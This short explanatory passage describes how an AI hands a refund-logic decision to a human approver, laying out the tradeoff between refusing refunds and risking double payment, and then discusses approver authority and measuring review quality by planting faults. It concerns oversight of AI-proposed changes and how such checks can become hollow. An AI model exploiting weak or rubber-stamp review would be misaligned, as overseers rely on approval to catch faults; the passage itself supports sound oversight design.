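> If the payment history is unavailable, should the function refuse all refunds or pay them and risk paying twice? Refusing would delay refunds for about 30 customers a month. Paying could cost up to $2,000 per outage and would break R2 as written. A test confirmed that the function can pay twice. Nobody has tested what happens if the history comes back halfway through a refund.

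The AI gives the human approver a summary of the choice, the drawbacks of each option, the requirement at stake and the remaining gap in the evidence. The approver can choose either option or ask for the test that would fill that gap. They should also be able to open the original request and the record of rejected findings, because the summary may leave out a point that matters to the decision.

The approver also needs enough time and the authority to say no. Their approval is worth little if refusing a change means missing a deadline their manager has already promised to a customer.

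To measure how often its approvers catch faults, a company can occasionally plant one in a change and remove it before the change goes live. If they catch 3 of 20 planted faults, the catch rate in the formula should be about 15%, not 60%, and a $40 review is worthwhile only for losses above about $13,000. In that case, the company should send them fewer changes, give them more time for each one, or stop treating their approval as a check.
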